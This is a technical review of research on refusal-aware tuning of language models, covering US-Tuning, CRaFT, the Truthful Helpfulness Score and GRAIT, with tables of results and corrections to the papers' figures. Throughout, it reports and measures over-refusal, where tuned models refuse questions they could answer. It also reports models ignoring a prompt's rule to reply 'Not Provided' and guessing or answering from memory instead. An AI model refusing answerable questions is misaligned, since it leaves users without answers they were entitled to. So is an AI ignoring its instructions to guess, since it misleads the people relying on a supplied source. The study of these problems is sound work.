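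Li and colleagues found that models often answer even when the prompt tells them to reply "Not Provided" if the passage is insufficient, sometimes using facts from outside the passage. In principle, that instruction should make training unnecessary. They cite earlier work in which hallucinations were more likely when the text differed only slightly from what the question asked, or when the answer required several steps of reasoning, and they built their test around slight differences.

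### A test made from near misses

Li and colleagues swapped passages between related questions in ASQA, a question-answering dataset from 2022. In the photoelectric-effect example, the question about the 1905 theory comes with the passage about the 1887 discovery. The benchmark has 3,320 "known" questions, which kept their own passages, and 3,320 "unknown" questions, which have a related passage that does not contain enough information to answer them.

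The model receives task instructions $i_{\text{task}}$, a question $q$ and a context $c$, and generates an answer

$$a=G(i_{\text{task}},q,c)$$

The instructions limit the model to the context, and the only correct reply to an unknown question is "Not Provided".

Suppose the question asks when the theory was developed. A model that replies "1887" has misread the passage, while one that replies "1905" is right about the history but has answered from memory, against its instructions. The benchmark counts both replies as failures. This is the correct way to score a tool that must base every statement on a supplied contract or medical record. But users of a general assistant might be happy with "1905", so a low score on unknown questions doesn't necessarily mean that a model states many falsehoods.

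The swap makes the test harder than one that pairs questions with random passages, where a mismatched topic would show that the answer is missing. The wording of the question gives no hint either, as it does in tests built on invented concepts, so the model has to compare the question with the passage in detail. The method depends on the swapped passage lacking the answer. A text about the 1887 discovery might also mention the theory of 1905, and a model that found the date there would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

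Before any tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat, the model Li and colleagues used for most of their experiments, answered 79.3% of the known questions correctly and replied "Not Provided" to 58.3% of the unknown ones.

### Stage one: sufficient or insufficient

The first stage, uncertainty-recognition tuning, doesn't ask the model to answer anything. The model sees a question and a passage, and its target is a single word, "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The training set contains every question twice, once with its own passage $c$ and once with a related one $c'$:

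$$D=\{(q_1,c_1),(q_1,c'_1),\dots,(q_n,c_n),(q_n,c'_n)\}$$

Because each question appears with both labels, the model can't reduce its loss by learning which questions tend to be unanswerable. If it ignores the passage, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69 per example. To do better, it has to compare the passage with the question.

Li and colleagues trained on only 646 examples from ASQA. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The training ran on a single consumer graphics card.

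After stage one, the model refused 84.4% of the unknown questions, up from 58.3%, but its accuracy on known questions fell from 79.3% to 52.4%. Per 100 questions of each kind, it lost 27 right answers and avoided 26 guesses. If both kinds are equally common, this is worthwhile when a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right answer does good. The tradeoff is much worse if most passages contain the answer. With 90 known questions and 10 unknown ones, the model would lose about 24 right answers and avoid fewer than 3 guesses, so a wrong answer would have to do about nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

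After stage one, Li and colleagues tuned the model on ordinary question answering, using 300 HotpotQA questions with standard prompts. Accuracy on known questions recovered to 77.0%, but accuracy on unknown ones fell to 20.9%. The model answered 79 of every 100 questions whose passage lacked the answer, almost twice as many as before it had any refusal training.

### Instructions that a model can learn to ignore

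Li and colleagues attribute both losses to what they call prompt-sensitivity reduction. They argue that tuning a model on a narrow task makes it less responsive to the instructions in its prompt, including the refusal rule.

The US-Tuning paper divides instructions into causal and non-causal ones. Causal instructions, such as a word limit or a required tense, directly change the response, while non-causal ones may leave it unchanged. For example, a request to give a reference if the input includes a file name has no effect when there is no file name. The paper suggests that models learn to ignore non-causal instructions because following them often makes no difference during training.

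The terms are a little misleading, since a conditional instruction does change the response whenever its condition holds. But the cross-entropy loss shows why it might be easy to unlearn. Let $r$ be the rule about replying "Not Provided". If the passage is sufficient, the target is the same answer $a$ with or without the rule. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss on such examples with

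$$P(a\mid i_{\text{task}},r,q,c)=P(a\mid i_{\text{task}},q,c)$$

If every training question has an answer, the data does not penalise a model for ignoring $r$. A ten-word limit, however, changes the target, so a model that ignores it gives the short reference answer a lower probability and has a higher loss.

### Stage two: practice at following instructions

The second stage, prompt-sensitive tuning, uses the same number of HotpotQA samples as the plain remedy but adds causal instructions. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write requirements that were certain to affect the response, such as limits on length or rules about tense and format. They selected the 28 most effective by hand and added one at random to the instructions for each question. GPT-4 then answered the questions with these instructions.

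A review loop checks the answers. GPT-4 writes an answer together with a check on whether it has followed every instruction. If the check includes the flag "not fulfilled", it tries again, and the loop ends when the flag no longer appears. With $i_{\text{causal}}$ for the added instruction and $R$ for the loop, the process is

$$a=R\big(G(i_{\text{task}}+i_{\text{causal}},q,c)\big)$$

Li and colleagues recorded GPT-4's replies from both steps and tuned the small model on them. Because GPT-4 checks its own replies, any reply that it wrongly marks as following an instruction goes into the training data as a good example.

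Stage two gives the model no new practice at refusing, because HotpotQA's questions come with documents that answer them. The model instead practises following word limits and formats, which apply to every question. The method relies on this practice also making the model follow the refusal rule, which applies only when the passage is insufficient.

### What each stage contributes

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on Llama 2 7B Chat. All figures are percentages.

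| Training | Known questions | Unknown questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 58.3 | 67.2 |
| Stage one only | 52.4 | 84.4 | 64.6 |
| Plain HotpotQA tuning only | 77.5 | 58.3 | 66.5 |
| Stage two only | 84.8 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| Stage one, then plain HotpotQA tuning | 77.0 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| Stage one, then stage two | 79.7 | 93.0 | 85.8 |

Without stage one, neither second step has much effect on refusals. Plain HotpotQA tuning leaves accuracy on unknown questions unchanged at 58.3%, and stage two raises it by 0.7 points. After stage one, tuning on the same 300 questions lowers accuracy by 63.5 points with plain prompts and raises it by 8.6 points with the added instructions. Stage two thus seems to need a model that has already learned to judge whether the given text is sufficient to answer the question, and it then makes that model apply the judgement.

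The full method improves on the untuned model for both known and unknown questions, and does so more cleanly than any of the memory-based methods. The model guessed on only 7 of every 100 unknown questions and lost no right answers. F1 can rise just because a model refuses more often, but indiscriminate refusal would have lowered accuracy on known questions.

The drop to 20.9% is harder to explain. If plain tuning had only made the model forget stage one, its refusals should have returned to near the original 58.3%. They fell far below that, although plain tuning didn't cause such a drop in a model that had skipped stage one. Stage one may have tied the model's judgement to the word "Insufficient", and 300 questions with ordinary answers may then have taught it that a request for an answer calls for a different response. The experiment can't test this guess. Li and colleagues report one score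 per model, so an unlucky training run could also account for part of the drop.

The two second steps also differ in more than one way. Stage two adds instructions and a review, and it replaces the dataset's reference answers with answers written by GPT-4. Those answers probably differ in length and style from HotpotQA's, which are mostly a few words long. Training on a stronger model's careful replies might help a small model follow prompts even without the 28 extra instructions. The gap between 20.9% and 93.0% is therefore evidence for stage two as a whole, but weaker evidence for the distinction between causal and non-causal instructions that motivated it.

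### Did plain tuning damage recognition or instruction-following?

A second test of Li and colleagues' explanation has the model answer the question and then tag the passage as sufficient or insufficient. If plain tuning had destroyed the model's ability to recognise an insufficient passage, its tags should be as poor as its refusals. If the model had only stopped following the refusal rule, its tags should still be good.

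The last column below is the share of unknown questions tagged "Insufficient" minus the share of known questions tagged the same way. A model whose tags were unrelated to the passage would have a gap of zero.

| Training | Known questions tagged correctly | Unknown questions tagged correctly | Unknown questions refused in the main test | Gap in tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 29.5% | 58.3% | 14.7 |
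| Stage one only | 81.3% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 65.3 |
| Stage one, then plain HotpotQA tuning | 87.1% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 53.8 |
| Stage one, then stage two | 88.0% | 66.0% | 93.0% | 54.0 |

The last two models' tagging scores differ by 0.7 points, which is well within chance for a test of 646 questions. Yet one refuses 21% of the unknown questions in the main test and the other refuses 93%. A difference in recognition can't explain that gap, so the larger part of Li and colleagues' claim holds. After plain tuning, the model could often recognise that the passage was insufficient but answered anyway.

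The results contradict the stronger claim that recognition was unharmed. After stage one alone, the model tagged 84.0% of unknown questions correctly. Plain tuning reduced this to 66.7%, and stage two reduced it by about as much. Some of the fall may reflect the model using the tag "Sufficient" more often, since accuracy on known questions rose by 6 or 7 points in both cases. But the gap, which allows for this, also shrank by more than 11 points.

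After stage one, accuracy on known questions fell by 27 points in the main test but by only 4 points in the tagging test. The model still recognised most sufficient passages as sufficient, so the loss of right answers must have had another cause. Stage one had trained the model only to produce one of two words, which may have made it worse at writing answers.

Tagging is an imperfect measure of recognition. The fully tuned model refuses 93.0% of unknown questions but tags only 66.0% of them as insufficient. It can't be refusing out of general habit, because it still answers 79.7% of the known questions correctly, so the tags must understate what it can recognise. A likely reason is that the model writes its answer first and may then be inclined to tag the passage as sufficient. The tagging test also uses the same pair of words as stage one, which could favour models that have been through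 that stage.

Across the eight models in Li and colleagues' 2024 results, accuracy on unknown questions in the two tests correlates at only about 0.4, though they describe the correlation as strong. The model tuned on plain HotpotQA is a large part of the reason the figure is so low, and this disagreement between the tests is what matters for the argument about instruction-following.

Later work on memory-based questions supports the same reading. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes models that admitted ignorance much less often after tuning on HotpotQA. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell questions within the model's knowledge from those outside it. After tuning, the probes still separated the two kinds well. When the researchers then gave the tuned model some honesty training, its honesty recovered substantially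 within 60 weight updates. They concluded that tuning probably disrupts how a model expresses what it knows about its own limits but leaves that knowledge in place.

Stage two of US-Tuning is about as brief. One pass through its 300 examples, in batches of four, takes 75 updates. However, fast recovery is only suggestive, because brief training can also teach a new habit of refusing. The probes are better evidence, but they show only that the information is present in the network, and the model may not use it when it replies.

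### Comparison with other models

The 2024 version compared US-Tuning with several models that had no training on the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo are OpenAI models from November 2023. Vicuna 7B and Self-RAG 7B are open models, the first tuned on conversations with ChatGPT and the second trained to screen retrieved text. The gap in tagging is measured as before.

| Model | Known questions | Unknown questions | F1 | Gap in tagging |
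|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.6% | 83.6% | 81.6% | 67.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 30.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 74.6% | 43.8% | 55.2% | 7.8 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 67.9% | 48.1% | 56.3% | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, untuned | 79.3% | 58.3% | 67.2% | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, US-Tuning | 79.7% | 93.0% | 85.8% | 54.0 |

Accuracy on known questions varies fairly little. Most of the differences in F1 come from the unknown questions, of which every untuned model except GPT-4 Turbo refused fewer than 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered more known questions correctly than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it also answered almost half of the unknown ones.

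Li and colleagues credit Self-RAG with a strong ability to reject questions, since it tagged 74.9% of the unknown ones as insufficient. But it also gave that tag to 54% of the known ones. Its tags distinguish known from unknown questions only slightly better than the untuned Llama's, and worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

The reported lead over GPT-4 differs between versions of the paper. The 2024 abstract claims a 9.4% increase in overall performance, but that number matches the gap on unknown questions alone (93.0% against 83.6%). The 2025 abstract gives 4.2%, which is the difference in F1 in percentage points. Li and colleagues' lead over GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, is 3.0 points. The reported 34.7% improvement on out-of-knowledge questions is also in percentage points, from 58.3% to 93.0%.

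A lead of 3 or 4 points over a far larger model is impressive for seven billion parameters, but the comparison favours the tuned model because it was trained on swapped ASQA passages and the OpenAI models were not. On the tagging test, GPT-4 Turbo is ahead, with an F1 of 83.3% against 75.4%. The tuned model's lead shows that a small model can match a 2023 or 2024 frontier model on one narrow task after a little training, which is useful to someone who needs a cheap model for that task. It doesn't show that the small model is better at judging text in general.

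Stage two also worked on a model that had learned to refuse in another way. Li and colleagues applied it to a model trained with Yang and colleagues' honesty method, which uses questions about the model's own memory, and the score rose from 61.1% to 80.8%. The honesty-trained model had never practised sorting passages into sufficient and insufficient, so stage one may not be the only suitable preparation. Stage two alone had hardly changed the number of refusals in Llama 2, which suggests that some earlier refusal training is needed. The honesty method followed by stage two still scored lower than US-Tuning's two stages, as expected, because the test closely resembles stage one.

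### Right answers lost

On its home benchmark, Llama 2 gave as many right answers after US-Tuning as before. Other results are less favourable.

Over-refusal, usually defined as the share of known questions that receive an "unknown" reply, rose by more than half, from 12.2% to 18.9%. Accuracy on known questions hardly changed, so the extra refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers. Users would probably prefer this, since they can check the passage if told that the answer is missing, but have no reason to check it if given a wrong answer. The over-refusal measure doesn't distinguish these refusals from ones that replace right answers.

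On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news, accuracy on known questions fell from 88.7% to 71.8%, or about 17 fewer right answers per 100. If nine in ten of a news service's questions came with a sufficient article, the tuned model would give about 15 fewer right answers per 100 questions overall. Even if it refused every question with an insufficient article, it would prevent at most 10 guesses. The trade would be worthwhile only if the service considered wrong answers considerably more harmful than missing ones.

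A larger model, the twelve-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, also lost right answers, falling from 94.2% to 84.7% on known questions. Llama 2, which started 15 points lower and so had less to lose, showed no such drop. Stage two trains a model to imitate GPT-4's replies, which may help a model that is weak at reading comprehension but hold back a stronger one. Alternatively, a strong model may already handle the clear cases, so the training mostly makes it treat sufficient passages as insufficient. Anyone applying the method to a current model should measure this loss first, because a newer model may already refuse well when the prompt asks it to.

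### Training data and test data from one source

Li and colleagues drew both the stage-one training examples and the benchmark from ASQA, and made the unknown questions in both by the same swap. They state that the two sets don't overlap, so the model has not memorised the test questions. But it has learned to recognise one kind of insufficiency, in which the passage answers a closely related question.

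A retrieved passage may also describe the right event but omit the detail in question, contain only one of the two facts that an answer requires, or be out of date. A model trained on swaps could learn to look for a mismatch between the question and the passage's main subject. This would fail when the subject is right but the detail is missing, and it could cause needless refusals when an article about one subject answers a question about another. The drop on RealtimeQA is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

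Li and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in the 2024 version, where they write that a training set with few unknown questions leaves the model weak on rare kinds of them, and that adapting the method to a particular dataset takes further tuning. They also note that they did not examine what Llama 2 had learned in pre-training, which may have included some of the tuning data. Such overlap matters less for unknown questions than for known ones. A model that remembers an ASQA answer can give it without reading the passage, and this is marked correct if the passage is sufficient and incorrect if it is not.

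### Errors in the reported comparisons

Several printed figures need correcting. For one untuned Gemma model, the reported F1 is 73.5%, but the F1 calculated from its accuracies on known and unknown questions is about 79.7%. Comparing the tuned model with the printed figure therefore overstates the gain by about 6 points. The 2024 version gives stage one's gain on unknown questions as 25.9% in one place and 16.9% in another, but the gain calculated from the accuracies is 26.1 points.

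A more serious error affects the claim in the 2025 abstract that US-Tuning also reduces hallucinations when a model answers from memory. Part of the evidence is a comparison on ParaRel and MMLU, the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used for R-Tuning. Li and colleagues report the results as average precision, which measures how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. But their figures for plain tuning and R-Tuning are identical to accuracies in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Those accuracies are also for the first LLaMA 7B, an older model than Llama 2.

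| Test (new domains) | Training | Printed as average precision | What the number is in R-Tuning's appendix | Average precision of LLaMA 7B in R-Tuning's own results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Plain tuning | 43.38 | Accuracy on all questions | 78.08 |
| ParaRel | R-Tuning | 69.54 | Accuracy on the 28% it answered | 74.61 |
| MMLU | Plain tuning | 38.56 | Accuracy on all questions | 66.38 |
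| MMLU | R-Tuning | 55.56 | Accuracy on the 13% it answered | 68.69 |

The two measures aren't interchangeable. A model whose confidence carried no information would have an average precision close to its accuracy, so a reader who took the printed 43.38 as average precision would conclude that plain tuning leaves a model's confidence uninformative, when the actual value is 78.08. In all four cases, the printed number is 5 to 35 points below the average precision that Zhang and colleagues measured. The R-Tuning comparison also mixes two versions of the method, because the printed figures come from the replacement version, R-Tuning-R, and the average precisions come from the padding version.

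A US-Tuning score higher than those in these rows therefore doesn't show that the method outperforms either baseline. A fair comparison would tune the same Llama 2 model with each method and compute average precision for all three.

The division of MMLU into known and unknown questions is also doubtful. The two groups are nearly the same size as R-Tuning's two test sets, which contain 2,439 questions from familiar domains and 9,155 from new ones. Zhang and colleagues treated the first half of MMLU's subjects as familiar and the second half as new, without checking which questions any model could answer. If Li and colleagues reused that division, whether a question is labelled known or unknown depends on where its subject appears in the list.

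R-Tuning's results show how poorly such labels would match a model's knowledge. Before tuning, LLaMA 7B correctly answered 26.8% of the questions from familiar domains and 31.1% of those from new ones, while LLaMA 13B correctly answered 41.4% and 47.6%. The questions that would count as unknown were slightly easier for both models. "Familiar" and "new" only describe what R-Tuning's models had seen in their refusal training, and a model trained on ASQA and HotpotQA has seen neither group. Such a model would be wrong to refuse more of the new questions, because it was more likely to get them right.

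These errors don't affect the ablation on contextual questions, where the F1 scores agree with the accuracies and every tuned model starts from the same Llama 2. The evidence that US-Tuning helps a model recognise passages that lack the answer is much stronger than the evidence that it helps a model recognise gaps in its own memory.

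## CRaFT: why tuned models refuse questions they could answer

A model trained to recognise gaps in its knowledge usually also refuses some questions it could have answered correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (AAAI 2025) attributes this over-refusal to two flaws in the training labels and proposes CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning) to correct them.

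The paper illustrates the problem with two falls in accuracy, from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. Both come from an earlier experiment in which Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on their strictest Idk dataset. The higher figure in each pair is the share of test questions that the untuned model got right in all ten attempts, and the lower is the share that the tuned model got right in a single attempt, so these aren't true before-and-after measurements.

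These falls probably understate the loss, because a model also gets some questions right only some of the time, and in CRaFT's own tests the same untuned model scored 54.0% on TriviaQA and 29.3% on Natural Questions.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

One cause of over-refusal is what the researchers call static conflict. Suppose an untuned model answers "Chicago" when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport and again when asked about Chicago Rockford International Airport. The first answer is right, but the second airport is in the city of Rockford. Relabelling by correctness keeps the O'Hare answer and replaces the Rockford answer with "I don't know". Because the model represents the two questions almost identically, training on the refusal can make it refuse both.

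To measure how often this happens, the researchers represent each question by the activations of the model's last layer. They compare two questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. The conflict rate is the share of unknown questions that have at least one very similar known question:

$$\text{conflict rate}=\frac{\#\{u\in U:\ \max_{k\in K}\cos(r_u,r_k)>s\}}{|U|}$$

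Here $U$ is the set of training questions with a refusal as the target, $K$ is the set of those that keep their answers, $r$ is a question's representation and $s$ is the similarity threshold. The numerator counts the questions in $U$ that meet the condition. Suppose four unknown questions have similarities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 to their closest known questions. At a threshold of 0.97, two of the four are in conflict, so the rate is 50%.

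The researchers found substantial conflict at this threshold on both Llama models they tested. However, the measure shows only that similar questions have different labels, not that this causes refusals. The mix of the data also matters. The refusal training sets in this study had four refusals for every answer, so a model that can't separate similar questions may refuse all of them.

CRaFT addresses this by considering certainty as well as correctness. The paper argues mathematically that a small change in a question's representation can abruptly change the probability of the right answer, while certainty changes smoothly. This isn't quite right, because the probability of any fixed answer also changes smoothly, as the gradient in the paper's appendix shows. The airport example suggests a better reason. Similar questions can have different right answers, so the same reply may be right for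 one and wrong for the other. Certainty depends only on the model's replies, so it should be similar for both questions.

### Answers learned during training

The other proposed cause is dynamic conflict. Labels reflect what the model could answer before training, but its answers change as it trains. In the paper's example, a model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" first answers 1 and later 3, the reference answer. Its training target is still "I don't know", so from then on training penalises the model for answering correctly.

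To see how common this is, the researchers tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered almost perfectly, a step they call rehearsal training. They then measured its correctness again on all 14,042 questions. For these multiple-choice questions, correctness means the probability that the model gives the right letter. It was below 0.5 for 5,175 questions before the tuning, and it rose for 3,571 of those, or 69%.

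Even a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement, so this does not mean that the model learned 69% of the missing answers. The results for the other questions are also evidence against learning. Correctness rose for only 1,169 (13%) of the 8,867 questions that began at 0.5 or above. Some of these had little room to rise, but the pattern would also appear if tuning had only made the model's probabilities less extreme.

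On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, improvement was much rarer. In three of the four rehearsal runs, about 12% of the questions with correctness below 0.5 improved, and in the run with the most training data, 22.5% did. Chance accounts for some of these improvements. If a model gets a question right one time in five, a second set of ten answers will contain more right ones than the first about 39% of the time, even without training. The low rates fit earlier evidence that models learn new facts slowly during tuning.

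### How CRaFT chooses its examples

CRaFT changes only the choice of training examples, in five steps.

1. The untuned model answers every training question, and the researchers score its correctness and certainty.
2. They give a copy of the model rehearsal training and score its correctness again.
3. They divide the questions into known and unknown by the untuned model's correctness, then discard unknown questions whose correctness rose.
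4. They keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest.
5. They replace the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" and tune the original model, not the rehearsed copy.

For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the probabilities of the four letters. With $\tilde M$ for the rehearsed copy and $M_0$ for the original model, certainty and the change in correctness are

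$$\text{Cer}=\sum_{a}p(a\mid q)\ln p(a\mid q),\qquad \Delta\mu=\text{Cor}(\tilde M)-\text{Cor}(M_0)$$

If one letter has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, certainty is −0.94. Four equal probabilities give −1.39, the lowest possible value. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers.

The AAAI version of *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* has errors in both formulas. The certainty formula has a minus sign before the sum, which would give the least certain questions the highest scores, although the text calls the quantity negative entropy and gives its correct range. The formula for the change in correctness subtracts the old certainty, instead of the old correctness, from the new correctness. The appendix of the longer version defines this change correctly.

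The paper is also inconsistent about questions whose correctness does not change. According to a figure caption, CRaFT drops unknown questions only if correctness rises, but the algorithm keeps them only if correctness falls. This matters for TriviaQA, because a question that the model got wrong in all ten attempts can't get any worse. The algorithm as printed would therefore remove the questions that most clearly need a refusal.

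Selecting unknown questions with low certainty also has a drawback. The Rockford question would probably be excluded, because the model is confident that the answer is Chicago. Excluding it removes the conflict with O'Hare, but training then never corrects the confident mistake. Meta did nearly the opposite with Llama 3, training it to refuse questions that it consistently got wrong.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

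The same paper introduced the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) because existing scores can rank the worse of two models higher. In one example, a model starts with 50 right and 50 wrong answers. It gives 30 right and 20 wrong answers after one kind of training, and 30 right and 15 wrong after another. The second result is better, but Yang and colleagues' honesty score is 80.0% for the first and 79.4% for the second. This is partly because their score gives no credit for questions that the model used to get wrong and now gets right.

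The paper defines THS geometrically, as a ratio of areas on a graph of right answers against wrong ones. With $P_c$ for the share of right answers and $P_w$ for the share of wrong ones, the definition simplifies to

$$\text{THS}=P_c^{\text{tuned}}-P_w^{\text{tuned}}\times\frac{P_c^{\text{untuned}}}{P_w^{\text{untuned}}}$$

THS uses the earlier points system, with the penalty for a wrong answer set to the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers. In the example above, the ratio is 1, so the two trained models score 30 − 20 = 10 and 30 − 15 = 15. The untuned model always scores zero, as does a model that refuses everything or refuses at random. Unlike F1, THS therefore doesn't rise when a model refuses more questions without getting better at choosing which to refuse.

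But the penalty depends on how accurate the untuned model was, not on how harmful a wrong answer is. For Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, a wrong answer cancels 4.1 right ones. For Llama 2 on Natural Questions, it cancels only 0.4. So THS favours caution on tests where the untuned model was already accurate, and favours answering where it was usually wrong.

### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

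The researchers trained models on 5,000 MMLU questions and tested them on other MMLU questions and on ARC-Challenge. Separately, they trained models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Their main baseline, Cor-RAIT, is R-Tuning with refusals as the target answers for questions the model got wrong. The project page for *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* labels the same results "R-Tuning". The test prompt allowed every model except the untuned one to refuse. Each cell shows the number of right answers, then wrong answers, per 100 questions.

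| Model and test | Untuned | Prompt only | Plain tuning | R-Tuning | CRaFT | THS, R-Tuning | THS, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 36.4 / 38.9 | 46.9 / 53.1 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC | 53.9 / 46.0 | 44.4 / 35.7 | 54.5 / 45.5 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 37.0 / 21.7 | 48.6 / 44.5 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 19.7 | 23.3 |
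| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 20.8 / 38.6 | 18.3 / 50.2 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 50.0 / 17.0 | 69.5 / 30.5 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 20.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC | 80.6 / 19.5 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 |
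| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 21.0 / 48.5 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

CRaFT has a higher THS than both plain tuning and R-Tuning in all eight rows. But it gives fewer right answers than R-Tuning in seven of them, which is surprising for a method designed to reduce over-refusal. It mostly works by refusing more questions and choosing them fairly well. On MMLU, Llama 3 gave 10.6 fewer right answers and 12.0 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions with CRaFT than with R-Tuning. Since 75% of R-Tuning's answers were right, refusing the same number of extra questions at random would have lost about 17 right answers.

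If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, CRaFT beats R-Tuning in six of the eight rows, though often only slightly. With Llama 3, it loses on ARC, where it gives 5.3 fewer right answers and only 3.5 fewer wrong ones, and very narrowly on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, telling the untuned Llama 3 that it may refuse gives a THS of 5.0, compared with 0.4 for CRaFT.

The ablations also fit the theory poorly. If stale labels cause over-refusal, discarding the questions whose correctness rose should restore right answers. With this filter alone, the models gave fewer right answers than with R-Tuning in all eight rows, possibly because the researchers kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed, so other unknown questions replaced the discarded ones.

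When training data was selected by certainty alone, the models gave more right answers on the open-ended questions, but also more wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 gave 3.9 more right answers and 2.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than with R-Tuning. Llama 3 gave 3.7 more right answers and 4.8 more wrong ones, and its THS fell from 18.8 to 12.8. On MMLU and ARC, both models gave fewer right answers with the same filter. The evidence therefore supports CRaFT as a way of choosing training data much more strongly than it supports the claim that the two conflicts explain over-refusal.

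### GRAIT: choosing examples by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, a follow-up from several of the same researchers, select examples by their effect on the model's weights. A gradient lists how the loss on an example changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a training example has gradient $g_o$ and a test example has gradient $g_u$, a small step on the training example changes the test loss by about

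$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_u\approx-\eta\,\langle g_o,g_u\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the brackets denote the inner product. For example, if a model has two weights and the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, −1), the inner product is 6 − 1 = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the test loss by about 0.05.

For each unknown question, GRAIT computes the gradient for training the model to refuse it. It keeps the unknown questions whose gradients best match the average over all of them, because those should teach refusal most efficiently. Among the known questions, it keeps those with the highest correctness.

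To limit over-refusal, GRAIT also gives more weight to examples that teach the model to refuse unknown questions without teaching it to refuse known ones:

$$I(x)=\langle g_x,\ \bar g_{\text{unknown}}-\bar g_{\text{known}}\rangle,\qquad \omega(x)=\frac{e^{I(x)/\tau}}{\text{average of }e^{I/\tau}}$$

Both averages, $\bar g_{\text{unknown}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{known}}$, use gradients towards "I don't know". The value of $\tau$ is 0.05, so two examples with $I$ values of 0.05 and 0.10 get weights of 0.54 and 1.46, and the second counts nearly three times as much in training.

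The table again gives right and wrong answers per 100 questions. The last column shows GRAIT with equal weights for all examples.

| Model and test | R-Tuning | CRaFT | GRAIT | GRAIT, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 43.5 / 27.1 | 42.8 / 26.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 | 55.2 / 26.5 | 54.1 / 26.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 52.2 / 35.9 | 47.8 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 | 41.9 / 18.1 |
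| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 22.6 / 60.9 | 26.7 / 62.0 | 20.8 / 49.7 | 20.1 / 48.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 50.4 / 6.9 | 49.6 / 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 70.2 / 8.7 | 69.1 / 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 56.6 / 28.3 | 57.8 / 27.7 | 55.3 / 18.3 | 54.3 / 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 25.1 / 74.9 | 27.0 / 57.6 | 21.9 / 38.8 | 21.6 / 39.1 |

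GRAIT gives fewer wrong answers than CRaFT in every row, and fewer right ones in seven of the eight. Some of the results are very good. With GRAIT, Llama 2 gave 9.4 fewer wrong answers and 0.5 more right ones on ARC, and Llama 3 gave 9.4 fewer wrong answers and 2.5 fewer right ones on TriviaQA. But overall, GRAIT reduces wrong answers by refusing more, so it does not solve over-refusal.

The weighting reduces over-refusal slightly. It adds 0.3 to 1.7 right answers per 100 questions in all eight rows, while wrong answers rise by at most 1.4 and usually hardly change. Zhu and colleagues explain that the gain is small because few examples teach the model to refuse only what it doesn't know. On MMLU, an example's effect on refusing unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with its effect on refusing known ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal "can only be alleviated, but not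 completely eliminated".

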